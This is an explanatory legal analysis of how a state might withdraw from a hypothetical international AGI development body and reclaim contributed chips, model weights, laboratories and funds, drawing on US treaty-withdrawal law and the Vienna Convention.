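# Legal means for a state to reclaim AI assets contributed to an international body upon withdrawal

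## What might a state give to an international AI body, and who would own it?

Some researchers have proposed that states develop advanced AI together through a joint body that would hold laboratories, chips, trained models and money for its members. A state that joined would hand over very valuable assets, and a later government might want them back. Whether it could lawfully reclaim them would depend on the body's founding treaty, the terms attached to each contribution, property law in the countries where the assets are located, and who owned the assets to begin with. No such body exists, so the evidence comes from written proposals, the treaties of other organisations and the record of states that left them, and has to be applied to AI by analogy.

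### A body that owns its own property

An international organisation is a body that states create by treaty for an agreed purpose. It has its own organs, usually an assembly of members, a smaller governing board and a permanent staff. The founding treaty, or charter, may be formally called a convention, statute or agreement. Most such organisations have separate legal personality, which means they can own property, make contracts and go to court in their own name rather than their members'. A 1946 convention on privileges and immunities lists these capacities for the United Nations. Chatham House notes that the convention of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives the laboratory the status and immunities of an intergovernmental organisation and provides for direct contributions from governments.

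If a state pays a fifth of an international body's budget, the body still has title to all of its buildings, meaning legal ownership as distinct from possession or a right to use them. The state has whatever rights the charter gives it, such as votes, access or a share of profit. Its position resembles that of a shareholder, who owns shares in a company but not the company's property.

The separation also protects members. When the International Tin Council ran out of money in 1985, its creditors tried to collect from its member states. The House of Lords rejected their claims in 1989 because the debts were the Council's own. A government that relies on the separation to avoid an organisation's debts will struggle to deny that separation when it wants an asset the organisation holds.

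A charter can instead make the members co-owners of assets, or leave the assets under national ownership and share only their use. At Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, the satellites belonged to the common system, while members had the right to own and operate their own earth stations, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). For AI hardware, the closest operating example is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a European Union body that pools publicly owned supercomputers across member states. Since a 2024 amendment, it has also run "AI Factories" that offer this capacity to European users for training AI, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). EuroHPC is a partial analogue at best, because it supplies computing power and does not own a leading model.

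### What there is to give

Laboratory sites and buildings cannot be moved, and title to them depends on the land law of the host state, the state where the organisation's premises stand. A state that contributes a laboratory may well be its host.

AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, are movable, expensive and individually identifiable. A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require each party to register its large chip clusters by location, type, quantity and, where available, serial number. The treaty's purpose is arms control, but a similar register would also help prove which member contributed which chips. This would not apply to chips that a body buys from a common budget, since no single member contributed them.

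Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A state that "gives" weights or code usually hands over a copy and can keep its own. A dispute over weights is therefore more likely to be about who may use them, and whether the body must delete its copy, than about who has them.

Intellectual property means the legal rights over such information, including patents, copyright and trade secrets. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) notes that frontier AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets to avoid revealing crucial technical details. Trade secret protection ends when the information is no longer secret, so a transfer to a body with many members is hard to reverse even if the legal documents are flawless. The paper also calls for an agreement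 that protects the intellectual property members bring and provides for sharing what they develop jointly. Members' own property and joint property will be difficult to separate when the body trains a new model starting from one member's old weights.

A state's cash contribution mixes with the body's other money on arrival, so the state can at most claim a sum, not the particular funds it sent.

Staff differ from other contributions because nobody can own or return them. A state can second researchers to the body and later invite them home, but they may prefer to stay, and their colleagues will keep what they learned from them. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, recalls that Britain and Canada mainly contributed research and some scientists to a project the United States controlled. After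 the war, the United States denied both countries access to the bomb.

### Gift, loan, lease, licence or shares

For a later government, the legal form of a contribution may matter more than its size. An outright gift transfers title to the body, which may then use, sell or scrap the asset. The giver keeps no claim unless the contribution agreement (a separate contract setting the terms for a particular asset) contains a reversion clause. Such a clause returns the asset, or the right to demand it, when a stated event occurs.

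A loan transfers possession of an asset but not title, and the borrower must eventually return it. A lease works in much the same way, but for a fixed term and in exchange for rent. The equivalent for model weights, code and other information is a licence, under which the owner permits use on conditions. The owner can end the licence if its terms allow, but doing so does not delete the licensee's copy.

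A state that buys shares in the body with chips gives up ownership of the chips, much as if it had donated them. When it leaves, it may have a claim to the value of its shares, if the charter recognises one, but the hardware belongs to the body.

A state can also contribute without transferring anything, by running part of the joint work on its own machines. Abecassis and colleagues point to a Franco-British collaboration on federated learning, a way of training one model across several computing centres while each centre keeps control of its data and equipment. A government that contributes this way can leave by switching off its machines. Federated training is less efficient, however. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model trained 1.7 to 2.3 times more slowly in a federated arrangement, and he also expects a cluster spread over several sites to have weaker information security.

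Whichever of these forms a state uses, a long-standing rule of property law prevents it from transferring more than it has. This rule is a serious constraint in AI because states own rather little of what is needed to build it. According to Belfield, a few large companies hold almost all the chips, talent, data and energy for the largest training runs. A government that wanted to contribute a company's model would first have to acquire it or bring the company into the arrangement. Belfield estimates that nationalising the leading American firms at market rates would cost trillions of dollars, and he expects expropriation to meet strong legal and political opposition, so he favours a public-private partnership. For chips, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which lets the government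 take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. However, the draft agreement also allows chips to remain privately owned if they are kept in monitored facilities.

If a company owns the weights and its home state has only a licence to use them, the state can pass on only the rights the licence allows, and the licence's restrictions still apply. The licence for Meta's Llama models, for example, prohibits most military uses. If the state later leaves the international body, any right to demand the weights back belongs to the company, which may not want to use it.

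### The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the most concrete current plan for a joint project in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than the people who do them now. He models the project on Intelsat and attaches a plain-English draft treaty.

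The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that matter to the semiconductor supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. The draft reserves 10% for countries "in good standing", roughly those that refrain from unauthorised frontier training and from aggression against members. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get none. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself, and major decisions would need two thirds.

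Members would contribute "financing and/or in-kind services or products". The organisation would contract development to one or more AI companies and would own the intellectual property in its work, including the resulting models. Half of its computing power would be in the US and half on the territory of other founders. MacAskill also proposes technical safeguards against a takeover by the host, such as splitting the encrypted weights between founders and fitting data centres with kill switches.

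The draft leaves large gaps for a state that might later withdraw, as it has no withdrawal clause and no rule on returning contributions. It specifies where the computing hardware is located but not who owns it. The ownership rule covers only the organisation's own work, so it does not settle who owns a model that a member contributed, though the organisation would presumably own any successor it trained from that model. Two thirds of the votes would also be enough to transfer intellectual property to a private company or release a model's weights to the public, and either decision could put an asset out of reach before any member asked for it back.

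A disappointed member could not easily add a right of return afterwards either. Amendments need the same two-thirds majority, which no coalition can reach if a member with 52% of the vote opposes it. The treaty is an interim arrangement to be renegotiated, with definitive terms due within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. That is unlikely to help a government that wants its chips back after three years.

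A company that had bought shares in the body in its own name would presumably keep them when its home state withdrew, unless the charter tied its shareholding to that state's membership.

These omissions probably don't reflect a considered policy. MacAskill describes the note as closer to work in progress and its specifics as almost certainly off-base, and *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents most of the work as part of a line of research that Forethought does not currently plan to pursue. Still, the real Intelsat had rules on paying departing members, which the note could have borrowed along with the voting system.

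### Exit terms in other proposals

Other plans for joint AI development also leave unsettled what a departing state would get back. Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized economies to pool funding, computing infrastructure, data and talent, with licensing rights and access in proportion to each one's contribution. Their proposal has no terms on withdrawal or return. Belfield outlines a US-led partnership with allies and companies, which "could always withdraw participation", and he counts the threat of exit as one of the few checks on American control. He does not specify what a departing ally would take with it, although the project's AI clusters would be in the United States.

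*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) goes further into institutional detail. It compares legal forms and prefers an EU joint undertaking, which would be a legal entity in its own right. It discusses expelling members for serious breaches and mentions that CERN's members commit to at least seven years of funding before they are, in theory, free to leave. Its chapters on membership, funding and legal form contain no rule on what happens to a departing member's contribution. This gap is striking because the plan would put about €25 billion into data centres in three years, and host countries might finance their own infrastructure.

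These four are a sample of a larger literature. According to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the Simon Institute has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under the label "CERN for AI". The label covers everything from testing institutes to joint model-building. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists further schemes for shared laboratories, including a Multinational AGI Consortium.

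*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a treaty with a detailed exit clause, though the treaty would halt dangerous AI development instead of pooling it. A party could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that period it would have to move its large chip clusters out of its territory into approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. A withdrawing state would thus give up hardware it had kept throughout its membership. Members of a joint project could have a similar motive for refusing to return chips and weights to a state about to compete with them. They might also be well placed to refuse, since a global development project could become powerful in comparison with any single signatory, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns.

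### State A

In a hypothetical case, State A joins an international AI body and contributes a laboratory on its own soil, $10 billion of AI chips, the weights of one model, and cash. Half the chips stay in State A, and the other half go to a data centre in State B, another member. The $10 billion figure is plausible. Abecassis and colleagues projected in late 2025, by extrapolating from past growth in hardware costs, that a single leading computing cluster would cost $10.8 billion in 2027.

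The legal position of each item depends on the form State A chose when it joined.

| Contribution | Where it is | If State A gave it outright | If State A kept a legal hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | State A | The body owns premises inside State A | The body is a tenant or borrower |
| $5 billion of chips | State A | The body owns machines on State A's soil | State A owns them and lends or leases them |
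| $5 billion of chips | State B | The body owns them and State B is the host | State A owns machines in a foreign country |
| Model weights | Wherever the body keeps copies | The body has a copy and the rights to it | The body has a copy under a licence |
| Cash | The body's accounts, until spent | State A has no claim to repayment | State A has a loan to collect, or shares |

A company in State A may have trained the model and may still own it, which adds to the doubt about ownership. Three years after the transfer, voters elect a government that opposed the project from the start. The new government gives notice of withdrawal and asks for everything back.

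## Can a US president withdraw from the body without Congress?

State A can claim a departing member's rights only if its withdrawal is valid. Suppose State A is the United States, and a new president signs a notice of withdrawal over the objections of many members of Congress who still support the project.

The other members would normally have to accept a withdrawal notice signed by the president. Under international law, a head of state can give notice on the state's behalf, so the notice is presumed valid if the charter permits withdrawal and the United States observes the notice period.

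A president could probably withdraw the United States from the body alone if Congress had passed no law against it. The Constitution lets the president make treaties if two thirds of the senators present agree, but it contains no rule on ending them, and the Supreme Court has never supplied one. A law against withdrawal would make the president's legal position much weaker, but opponents might still struggle to find a court that would enforce it.

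### From shared power to presidential practice

Because the Constitution does not say who can end a treaty, American lawyers give weight to what past presidents and Congresses did. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces that record from 1798. As hostilities with France approached that year, Congress passed and President John Adams signed a statute declaring that four treaties with France no longer bound the United States. Thomas Jefferson cited the statute to support the view that only the legislature could end a treaty. Many later commentators consider it an anomaly. It is the only time Congress has tried to end a treaty directly, without relying on the president to notify the other side, and some attribute it to Congress's war powers.

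For most of the 19th century, Congress and the president acted together to end treaties. Congress authorised or instructed the president to give notice, and presidents regularly complied. In 1846 Congress called for an end to the agreement with Britain on the Oregon Territory. James Buchanan, then secretary of state, told the American envoy in London that "Congress have spoken their will upon the subject" and that the president had a duty to conform. In rare cases the Senate alone authorised notice, as it did for a commercial treaty with Denmark in 1855. At other times Congress approved notice that the president had already given.

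Presidents began to act alone in 1899, when the McKinley administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland. In 1909 the State Department's solicitor still advised that joint action was the more "effective and unquestionable" method. Unilateral withdrawals became more common under Franklin Roosevelt and were the norm by the end of the twentieth century. Even so, in 1986 Congress ordered the Reagan administration to end an air services agreement with South Africa, and the administration obeyed.

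This record is good evidence that presidents may leave treaties when Congress does not object, but much weaker evidence about what happens when Congress objects, because few of these exits were contested.

### Goldwater v. Carter

Only one case about withdrawing from a treaty has reached the Supreme Court. In December 1978, after deciding to recognise the People's Republic of China, President Jimmy Carter gave Taiwan notice that the United States would end their 1954 mutual defence treaty, which either side could leave with a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and 24 other current and former members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed legislative approval.

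Judge Oliver Gasch ruled twice in *Goldwater v. Carter*. On 6 June 1979 he dismissed the case because the members of Congress who had sued had not shown an injury a court could recognise. Within hours the Senate voted 59 to 35 for wording that required its approval before any mutual defence treaty could end. The vote only chose the text of a resolution, which the Senate never passed, but Gasch took it as a sign that Congress wanted a part in the decision. In October he reversed himself and held that Carter needed either the Senate's consent or the approval of both houses to end the treaty.

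The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Senator Barry Goldwater et al. v. James Earl Carter* (1979) reversed the lower court, but on deliberately narrow grounds. The judges stressed that the treaty had a termination clause, that the Senate had consented to the clause without reserving a role for itself, and that the Senate had taken no final action since Carter's notice. They held that the president could act alone in "these precise circumstances". They expressly left open whether the Senate could reserve a role in withdrawal when it consents to a treaty, a question that drafters of an AI treaty would want answered.

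In December 1979, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Goldwater v. Carter* without hearing oral argument. It set aside the appeals court's judgment and ordered the trial court to dismiss the complaint. Six justices supported that result, but no five agreed on a reason.

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, called the dispute a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. He reasoned that the Constitution spells out the Senate's part in approving a treaty but not in ending one, and that different treaties may call for different procedures. He saw no legal standard for a judge to apply, and he thought Congress had enough powers of its own to defend its interests.

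Justice Lewis Powell rejected that argument with a hypothetical. If a president signed a defence treaty and declared it in force after the Senate had voted it down, Rehnquist's approach would make the treaty's validity a political question too, although the Constitution plainly answers that question. Powell still voted to dismiss the case as premature. Congress had taken no official action against Carter, and Powell thought courts should wait until the two branches reach a "constitutional impasse". If Congress had formally challenged the president, he wrote, the Court would have had a duty to decide.

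Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result and gave no reasons. Harry Blackmun and Byron White wanted a full hearing. Only William Brennan addressed the merits. He would have upheld Carter's action because ending the Taiwan treaty was a necessary part of recognising the government in Beijing, and recognition belongs to the president.

The case therefore does not settle who may end a treaty. Brennan's reasoning would not apply to leaving an AI body, which involves no decision to recognise a government. The Supreme Court vacated the appeals court's ruling for Carter, so that ruling no longer has legal force. Rehnquist's opinion has nevertheless influenced lower courts. In 2002 a federal judge relied on the political question doctrine to dismiss a suit by members of Congress against George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

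### Would a court hear the case today?

A later decision makes courts more likely to hear a challenge to a withdrawal if Congress has legislated. Congress had passed a statute allowing Americans born in Jerusalem to have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace in their passports. The State Department refused to apply it, and Menachem Zivotofsky's family sued. The government argued that courts had no authority to decide the case. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), Chief Justice Roberts rejected that argument because the family wanted judges to enforce a specific statutory right, and courts ordinarily decide whether statutes are constitutional.

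If a president left an AI body despite a statute forbidding it, a judge would face the same kind of question, and the impasse that Powell wanted to see would exist. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, find it hard to imagine judges ruling on withdrawal even then. But the precedents they rely on, *Goldwater* and the Bush case, involved no statute forbidding the exit. The Congressional Research Service rightly gives more weight to that difference, though it expects government lawyers to keep citing Rehnquist.

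The harder obstacle is standing, the rule that a plaintiff must have suffered a personal, concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. A general interest in seeing the president obey the law is not enough. Individual members of Congress usually fail this test, because an exit without a vote injures Congress as an institution. Their chances improve if the president's action has completely nullified a vote and their chamber has authorised the suit.

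Private plaintiffs may do better. In an interview with Jack Goldsmith, *Can Trump Pull Out of NATO?*, the law professor Curtis Bradley suggests that American contractors with NATO, or Americans who work for it, could sue over lost income. An international AI body would have many such contractors and employees. A chip supplier could point to a cancelled order, and an American engineer on the body's staff could point to a lost job. Under MacAskill's plan, companies could also own shares in the body. Each plaintiff would still have to prove that the US exit caused the loss.

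A year's notice period would give such a case time to move through the courts, but even a win might achieve little. The Congressional Research Service warns that a court could block a withdrawal from NATO and still be unable to make the president honour the alliance's commitments. A president forced to remain in an AI body might likewise stop sending researchers or delay chip deliveries.

### Three views of the president's power

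If a court did reach the merits, it would probably start from a case about steel. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the standard test of presidential power, and it sorts cases according to what Congress has done:

- If Congress has authorised the president's action, presidential power is at its maximum.
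- If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the action falls in a "zone of twilight" where the two branches may share power or the division between them is uncertain.
- If Congress has forbidden it, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". The president can win only by showing that the Constitution gives the power to the president alone and so disables Congress from legislating on the subject.

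Most modern withdrawals belong in the zone of twilight. The three main legal views differ over what happens there and at the lowest ebb.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the rest of the executive branch, has adopted the broadest view, that the power to withdraw belongs exclusively to the president. It did so in a dispute over the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members make unarmed surveillance flights over one another's territory. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal. In May 2020 the Trump administration told Congress of its decision to withdraw and sent the notice without waiting. The Office's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) argues that the waiting period was unconstitutional.

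The argument begins with the president's role in making treaties. Only the president negotiates them, and the president may decline to ratify even after the Senate consents, so Senate consent permits the president to join a treaty but does not require it. A treaty with a withdrawal clause gives the United States a right to leave, and using that right means sending a diplomatic message to foreign governments, which is the president's job. If Congress could set conditions on when the president sends that message, it would be exercising a share of the power itself. The opinion draws support from *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), where the Supreme Court held that only the president can recognise foreign states. The Constitution mentions neither recognition nor withdrawal, and the Court reasoned that the country must speak with one voice on recognition. Supporters of presidential power also draw an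 analogy with dismissals, since presidents can fire many senior officials whom they could not have appointed without the Senate.

Bradley replies that recognition starts with the president, whereas a treaty starts with the Senate's consent. He told Goldsmith that presidents in the country's first hundred years worked with Congress to end treaties and appeared to think they had to. When the executive branch later began to act alone, it did not insist that its power was exclusive. *The potential US withdrawal from NATO under American law*, an analysis from the Polish research institute PISM, likewise dates the claim of exclusivity to 2020. Before then, the executive had claimed that it could act independently where Congress had not objected. In 2018, the same Justice Department office found that the president could lawfully withdraw from NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, as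 Klehm (2020) reports in *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations Related to NAFTA*. According to Bradley, a large part of its reasoning was that Congress had not restricted the president, which would have been irrelevant if Congress had no power to do so.

In the 2020 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel also accepted that Congress has significant powers over war, commerce and foreign aid, and that their use may sometimes permissibly affect foreign relations. It thought the Open Skies provision used none of these powers and merely regulated a diplomatic message. A law on an AI body could be different, because it might fund the project, control chip exports and set terms for federal property, all subjects on which Congress plainly can legislate.

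The prevailing view among specialists, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that the president may withdraw unless Congress forbids it. The *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, adopted this view in section 313 in 2018. Under that section, the president may withdraw if the exit is lawful under international law and Congress has not limited it in advance.

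The best argument for this view is that it fits both a century of unilateral exits and the strong presumption that presidents must obey statutes. On this view, the exits do not prove that Congress could never have objected. Bradley also points out that the Senate could probably have consented to the NATO treaty on condition that the president return to it before using the exit clause. Defenders of exclusive presidential power would then have to explain why Congress as a whole could not impose the same condition by statute.

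But a court might not apply Jackson's test as strictly as Bradley expects. Goldsmith largely agrees with him but points out that presidents have recently won cases at the lowest ebb, including *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*. He says that in those cases the Supreme Court asked only whether the power was exclusive and did not seem to put any special burden on the president.

Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, thinks both of these views give the president too much power. His *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018) proposes a **mirror principle**, under which leaving an agreement should require about as much legislative approval as entering it. A president could still end an agreement lawfully made without Congress, but would need approval from Congress or two thirds of the Senate to leave a treaty, even if no statute required it.

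Koh argues that the Constitution's silence cannot support a blanket rule for thousands of agreements on every subject. He uses Rehnquist's remark that different treaties may need different procedures as a reason to tailor the rule to the agreement. Treaties, like statutes, are also part of the supreme law of the land, and a president cannot repeal a statute alone. The policy argument is that one person should not be able to undo commitments that took broad support to make. This argument is especially strong for an AI body, because a later president who rejoined might find that the project had moved on or that the other members no longer wanted to share their best models.

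Modern practice offers little support for Koh's principle, and no US court has squarely adopted it. The United States has left dozens of treaties since *Goldwater*, almost always on the president's decision alone. The Senate also routinely approves treaties with exit clauses, knowing that presidents claim the right to use them. If withdrawal always required a two-thirds Senate vote, 34 senators could keep the country in a body that the president and most of Congress wanted to leave. Koh's alternative of approval by both houses reduces that problem.

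The table sets out what each view would mean for a president who wanted to leave an AI body alone.

| How the United States joined, and what Congress has done | Office of Legal Counsel, 2020 | Restatement and Bradley | Koh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate-approved treaty, no statute on exit | May leave | May leave | Needs approval |
| Senate-approved treaty, statute forbids exit | May leave | May not leave | Needs approval |
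| Agreement that Congress approved by statute, no rule on exit | May leave | Probably may leave | Needs approval |
| Agreement the president lawfully made alone, no statute on exit | May leave | May leave | May leave |

The evidence best supports the middle view, under which the outcome depends largely on whether Congress legislates before a president decides to leave.

### The NATO statute as a model

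Congress has once prohibited a president from leaving a treaty unilaterally, in section 1250A of the defence authorisation act for 2024. The section, which became law in December 2023, appears to be the first such statute and covers only the North Atlantic Treaty. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, sponsored it with Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator and now secretary of state. The defence act for 2020 had taken the milder step of barring the use of funds to withdraw, as *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) notes.

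The new provision, titled *Limitation on withdrawal from the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* in the U.S. Code, forbids the president to "suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" without an act of Congress or the consent of two thirds of the senators present. It cuts off money for any withdrawal that lacks such approval. The president must also consult the foreign affairs committees and notify them at least 180 days before acting on any decision to leave.

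Supporters of an AI body could copy this text almost word for word into the law approving membership. A president who then withdrew without Congress would be acting where Jackson considered presidential power to be at its "lowest ebb", and the withdrawal would create the conflict between the branches that was missing in *Goldwater*. The Senate could attach a similar condition to its consent to the treaty, although no court has ruled on whether such a condition would bind a president.

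An AI version should also fix two weaknesses in the original. An early draft of section 1250A provided a way to authorise lawsuits on behalf of the Senate or the House, but the final text left it out. Restoring it would help either chamber establish standing to sue. The NATO provision also covers formal exit but does little about a president who stays in and stops cooperating. This gap is bigger for AI, because a president who controlled 52% of the votes in MacAskill's body could block its important decisions and take most ordinary ones without ever giving notice of withdrawal. At the International Monetary Fund, a 1945 statute prevents the executive from agreeing to certain steps, such as a change in the US quota, unless Congress authorises them. A law on the AI body could similarly restrict how the president votes the American shares.

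No such statute could make membership permanent, because a later Congress can repeal it by ordinary legislation, and a president who wanted to leave would sign the repeal. The executive branch has not withdrawn its 2020 opinion, so a president might also ignore the ban and wait for someone to sue. As of February 2026, no court had ruled on whether a statute can restrict withdrawal from a treaty.

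Congress could still put pressure on the president in other ways, such as controlling spending, holding up nominations and, at the extreme, impeachment. It can also preserve the substance of a relationship after a treaty ends. When Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for supplying the island with defensive weapons. Congress could similarly fund joint AI research with former partners, if they were willing.

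### If the body rests on a statute or an executive agreement

The United States might join an AI body without a Senate-approved treaty. Congress could approve membership by a simple majority in each house, as it has for major trade agreements, or the president could sign an agreement on executive authority alone.

A president who joins an international body without Congress can also leave it without Congress. US membership can then change quickly, as it has with the Paris climate agreement. Barack Obama joined without a Senate vote, Donald Trump withdrew, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again in his second term. Nevitt and Patel treat Paris as a sole executive agreement, which a president may enter and leave without consulting Congress. Koh disagrees about Paris because he thinks Congress had implicitly authorised the president to make climate agreements but not to withdraw from them.

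An AI project that held billions of dollars of federal assets could hardly remain a purely presidential matter, because only Congress can appropriate the money for it. A court would then ask what Congress had approved and whether it had set terms for leaving. Bradley told Goldsmith that, for sole executive agreements in general, he would look more at the subject of the agreement than at how the president chose to make it. An agreement to exchange prisoners of war might fall within the president's exclusive powers, but an agreement to run a joint laboratory on appropriated funds seems much less likely to.

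If Congress approved membership by statute and set no rule for leaving, the president could probably still withdraw. But the statute would remain in force, because a president cannot repeal legislation by giving notice of withdrawal. The Congressional Research Service makes this point about the many laws that mention NATO. A law that authorised officials to hand chips to an AI body, or gave the body legal immunities in the United States, could therefore still apply after the country had left. A valid withdrawal would not by itself authorise the government to take property back by force.

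### The World Health Organization and the 2026 withdrawals

The US departure from the World Health Organization (WHO) shows how far conditions set by Congress restrain a president in practice. The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. When Congress approved membership by joint resolution in 1948, it reserved the right for the United States to leave on one year's notice, provided that its financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year".

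Trump first gave notice in July 2020. Biden cancelled the notice on taking office in January 2021, before the year was up. Trump ordered withdrawal again when he returned to office in January 2025. The exit took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after the new notice, so the administration met the first condition.

The United States did not pay what the WHO said it owed, which news reports put at between $130 million and $260 million. The administration denied that the law required payment before departure. That reading is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which makes payment a condition of the right to leave. The wording leaves some room for argument, since "current" could refer to the year of the notice or the year of the exit, and older arrears may fall outside it. The United States nevertheless left the organisation without paying the bill. A contribution agreement for AI assets should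 therefore not rely on a condition in US law alone to ensure that a departing United States pays its debts.

On 7 January 2026, two weeks before the WHO exit took effect, Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, conventions and treaties. For the 31 linked to the United Nations, the order defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding to the extent the law permitted, so not every item on the list involved terminating a treaty.

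The clearest test of treaty power on the list is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty that underlies the Paris agreement. The Senate had approved it unanimously. Trump did not ask the Senate before announcing the exit, and Congress had never passed a law forbidding withdrawal. Nevitt and Patel therefore place the withdrawal in the zone of twilight and expect it to stand. They also think a future president could rejoin based on the Senate's 1992 vote, because that consent did not require continuous membership. If the same reasoning held for an AI treaty, the United States could leave and return as the presidency changed hands, although the other members might not restore its old shares or access.

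### Courts in other countries

If State A were not the United States, its own constitution would decide who could give notice, and some courts have been more willing than American ones to require a legislative vote. In January 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled by eight to three in *Miller* that ministers could not start Britain's departure from the European Union without an act of Parliament. Membership had given people rights in domestic law, and ministers could not remove those rights by using their power over foreign affairs. That reasoning does not cover every treaty, so a British government could probably withdraw from an AI body without an act of Parliament unless membership had a comparable effect on domestic law.

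The following month, South Africa's High Court in Pretoria went further. It held that the government should have obtained Parliament's approval before giving notice that it was leaving the International Criminal Court (ICC), because Parliament had to approve the country's entry into the treaty. This is close to Koh's mirror principle. The court declared the notice invalid and ordered the government to revoke it, and the government did so in March 2017.

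In *Pangilinan v. Cayetano* (2021), the Philippine Supreme Court considered President Rodrigo Duterte's withdrawal of the Philippines from the ICC without the Senate's approval. It said that a president could withdraw from some treaties alone, but not if the Senate had agreed to join on the condition that it also approve any withdrawal, or if Congress had authorized the treaty beforehand. The Philippines had already been out of the ICC for two years, however, and the court dismissed the challenge as moot.

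## Does withdrawal undo a transfer already made?

A valid withdrawal ends a state's future duties to an international AI body, but it does not reverse what the state has already done. If State A gave chips to the body three years ago, the body still owns them after State A leaves. To get them back, State A would need a term in the charter or contribution agreement, or a legal ground for undoing the original transfer, and most of the legal grounds available to it would only allow it to leave.

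### The default rule

The rule comes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 treaty about how states make, interpret and end treaties. It covers the charters of international organisations, subject to any special rules an organisation has. Under Article 70 (*Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), a state no longer has to perform the treaty once its withdrawal takes effect, which may be a year after it gives notice. But withdrawal "does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation" that the parties created by carrying out the treaty before that date.

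States can agree on a different rule, either in the charter or when a member leaves. The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the text on which the Convention is based, confirms that such terms prevail. Some treaties repeat the default, as the withdrawal clause of the ITER fusion project does. States can also negotiate a handover decades after the original agreement, as the United States and Panama did over the canal.

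The default rule preserves obligations a state incurred before withdrawing, as well as transfers it had already made. During drafting, Britain complained that the article did not deal with these obligations. Humphrey Waldock, the Commission's rapporteur, replied in his *Sixth Report on the Law of Treaties* (1966) that the Commission had "certainly assumed" that accrued obligations and vested rights would survive. He proposed saying so expressly, and the final wording covers both.

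A completed gift of title therefore survives withdrawal. State A fulfilled its promise to transfer the chips when it delivered them and made the body their owner, so no duty under that promise remained for withdrawal to end. Strictly, Article 70 governs relations between State A and the other member states, and an organisation is not usually a party to its own charter. But the body's title also rests on the property law of the place where it received the chips. State A would need a legal rule that returned title to it, and withdrawing from a treaty does not normally have that effect.

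If State A only lent the chips, it keeps its right to get them back when it withdraws. The terms of the loan determine when it can collect them. A ten-year lease in a separate contribution agreement might remain in force for all ten years even if State A left the body in year three, because withdrawing from the charter does not automatically end the separate agreement.

Promises that State A has not yet carried out are the easiest to escape. If it had also promised to deliver another $2 billion of chips every January for five years, withdrawal would release it from every delivery due after the exit took effect. It would still owe any late deliveries and any that fell due during the notice period.

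According to the Commission's commentary, Article 70 concerns only the rights of states, not the "vested interests" of individuals. A company that had leased chips or licensed a model to the body would therefore have to rely on its own contract and on national law.

### The United States and the Vienna rules

The United States has never joined the Convention. It signed on 24 April 1970, and President Nixon sent the text to the Senate the following year, but the Senate has not consented.

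Many of the Vienna Convention's rules nevertheless apply to the United States as customary international law, which develops from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. The Secretary of State's report to Nixon, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), described the Convention as already "generally recognized as the authoritative guide" to treaty law. A later State Department statement, reproduced in the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), accepts "many of the provisions" as custom. Legal guidance from NOAA, the US oceans and weather agency, is broader and describes the Convention as an authoritative restatement of custom.

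American lawyers could use the word "many" to dispute a particular article, but they would find it hard to dispute Article 70 because Waldock recorded that the US government had welcomed an earlier draft as "a useful clarification".

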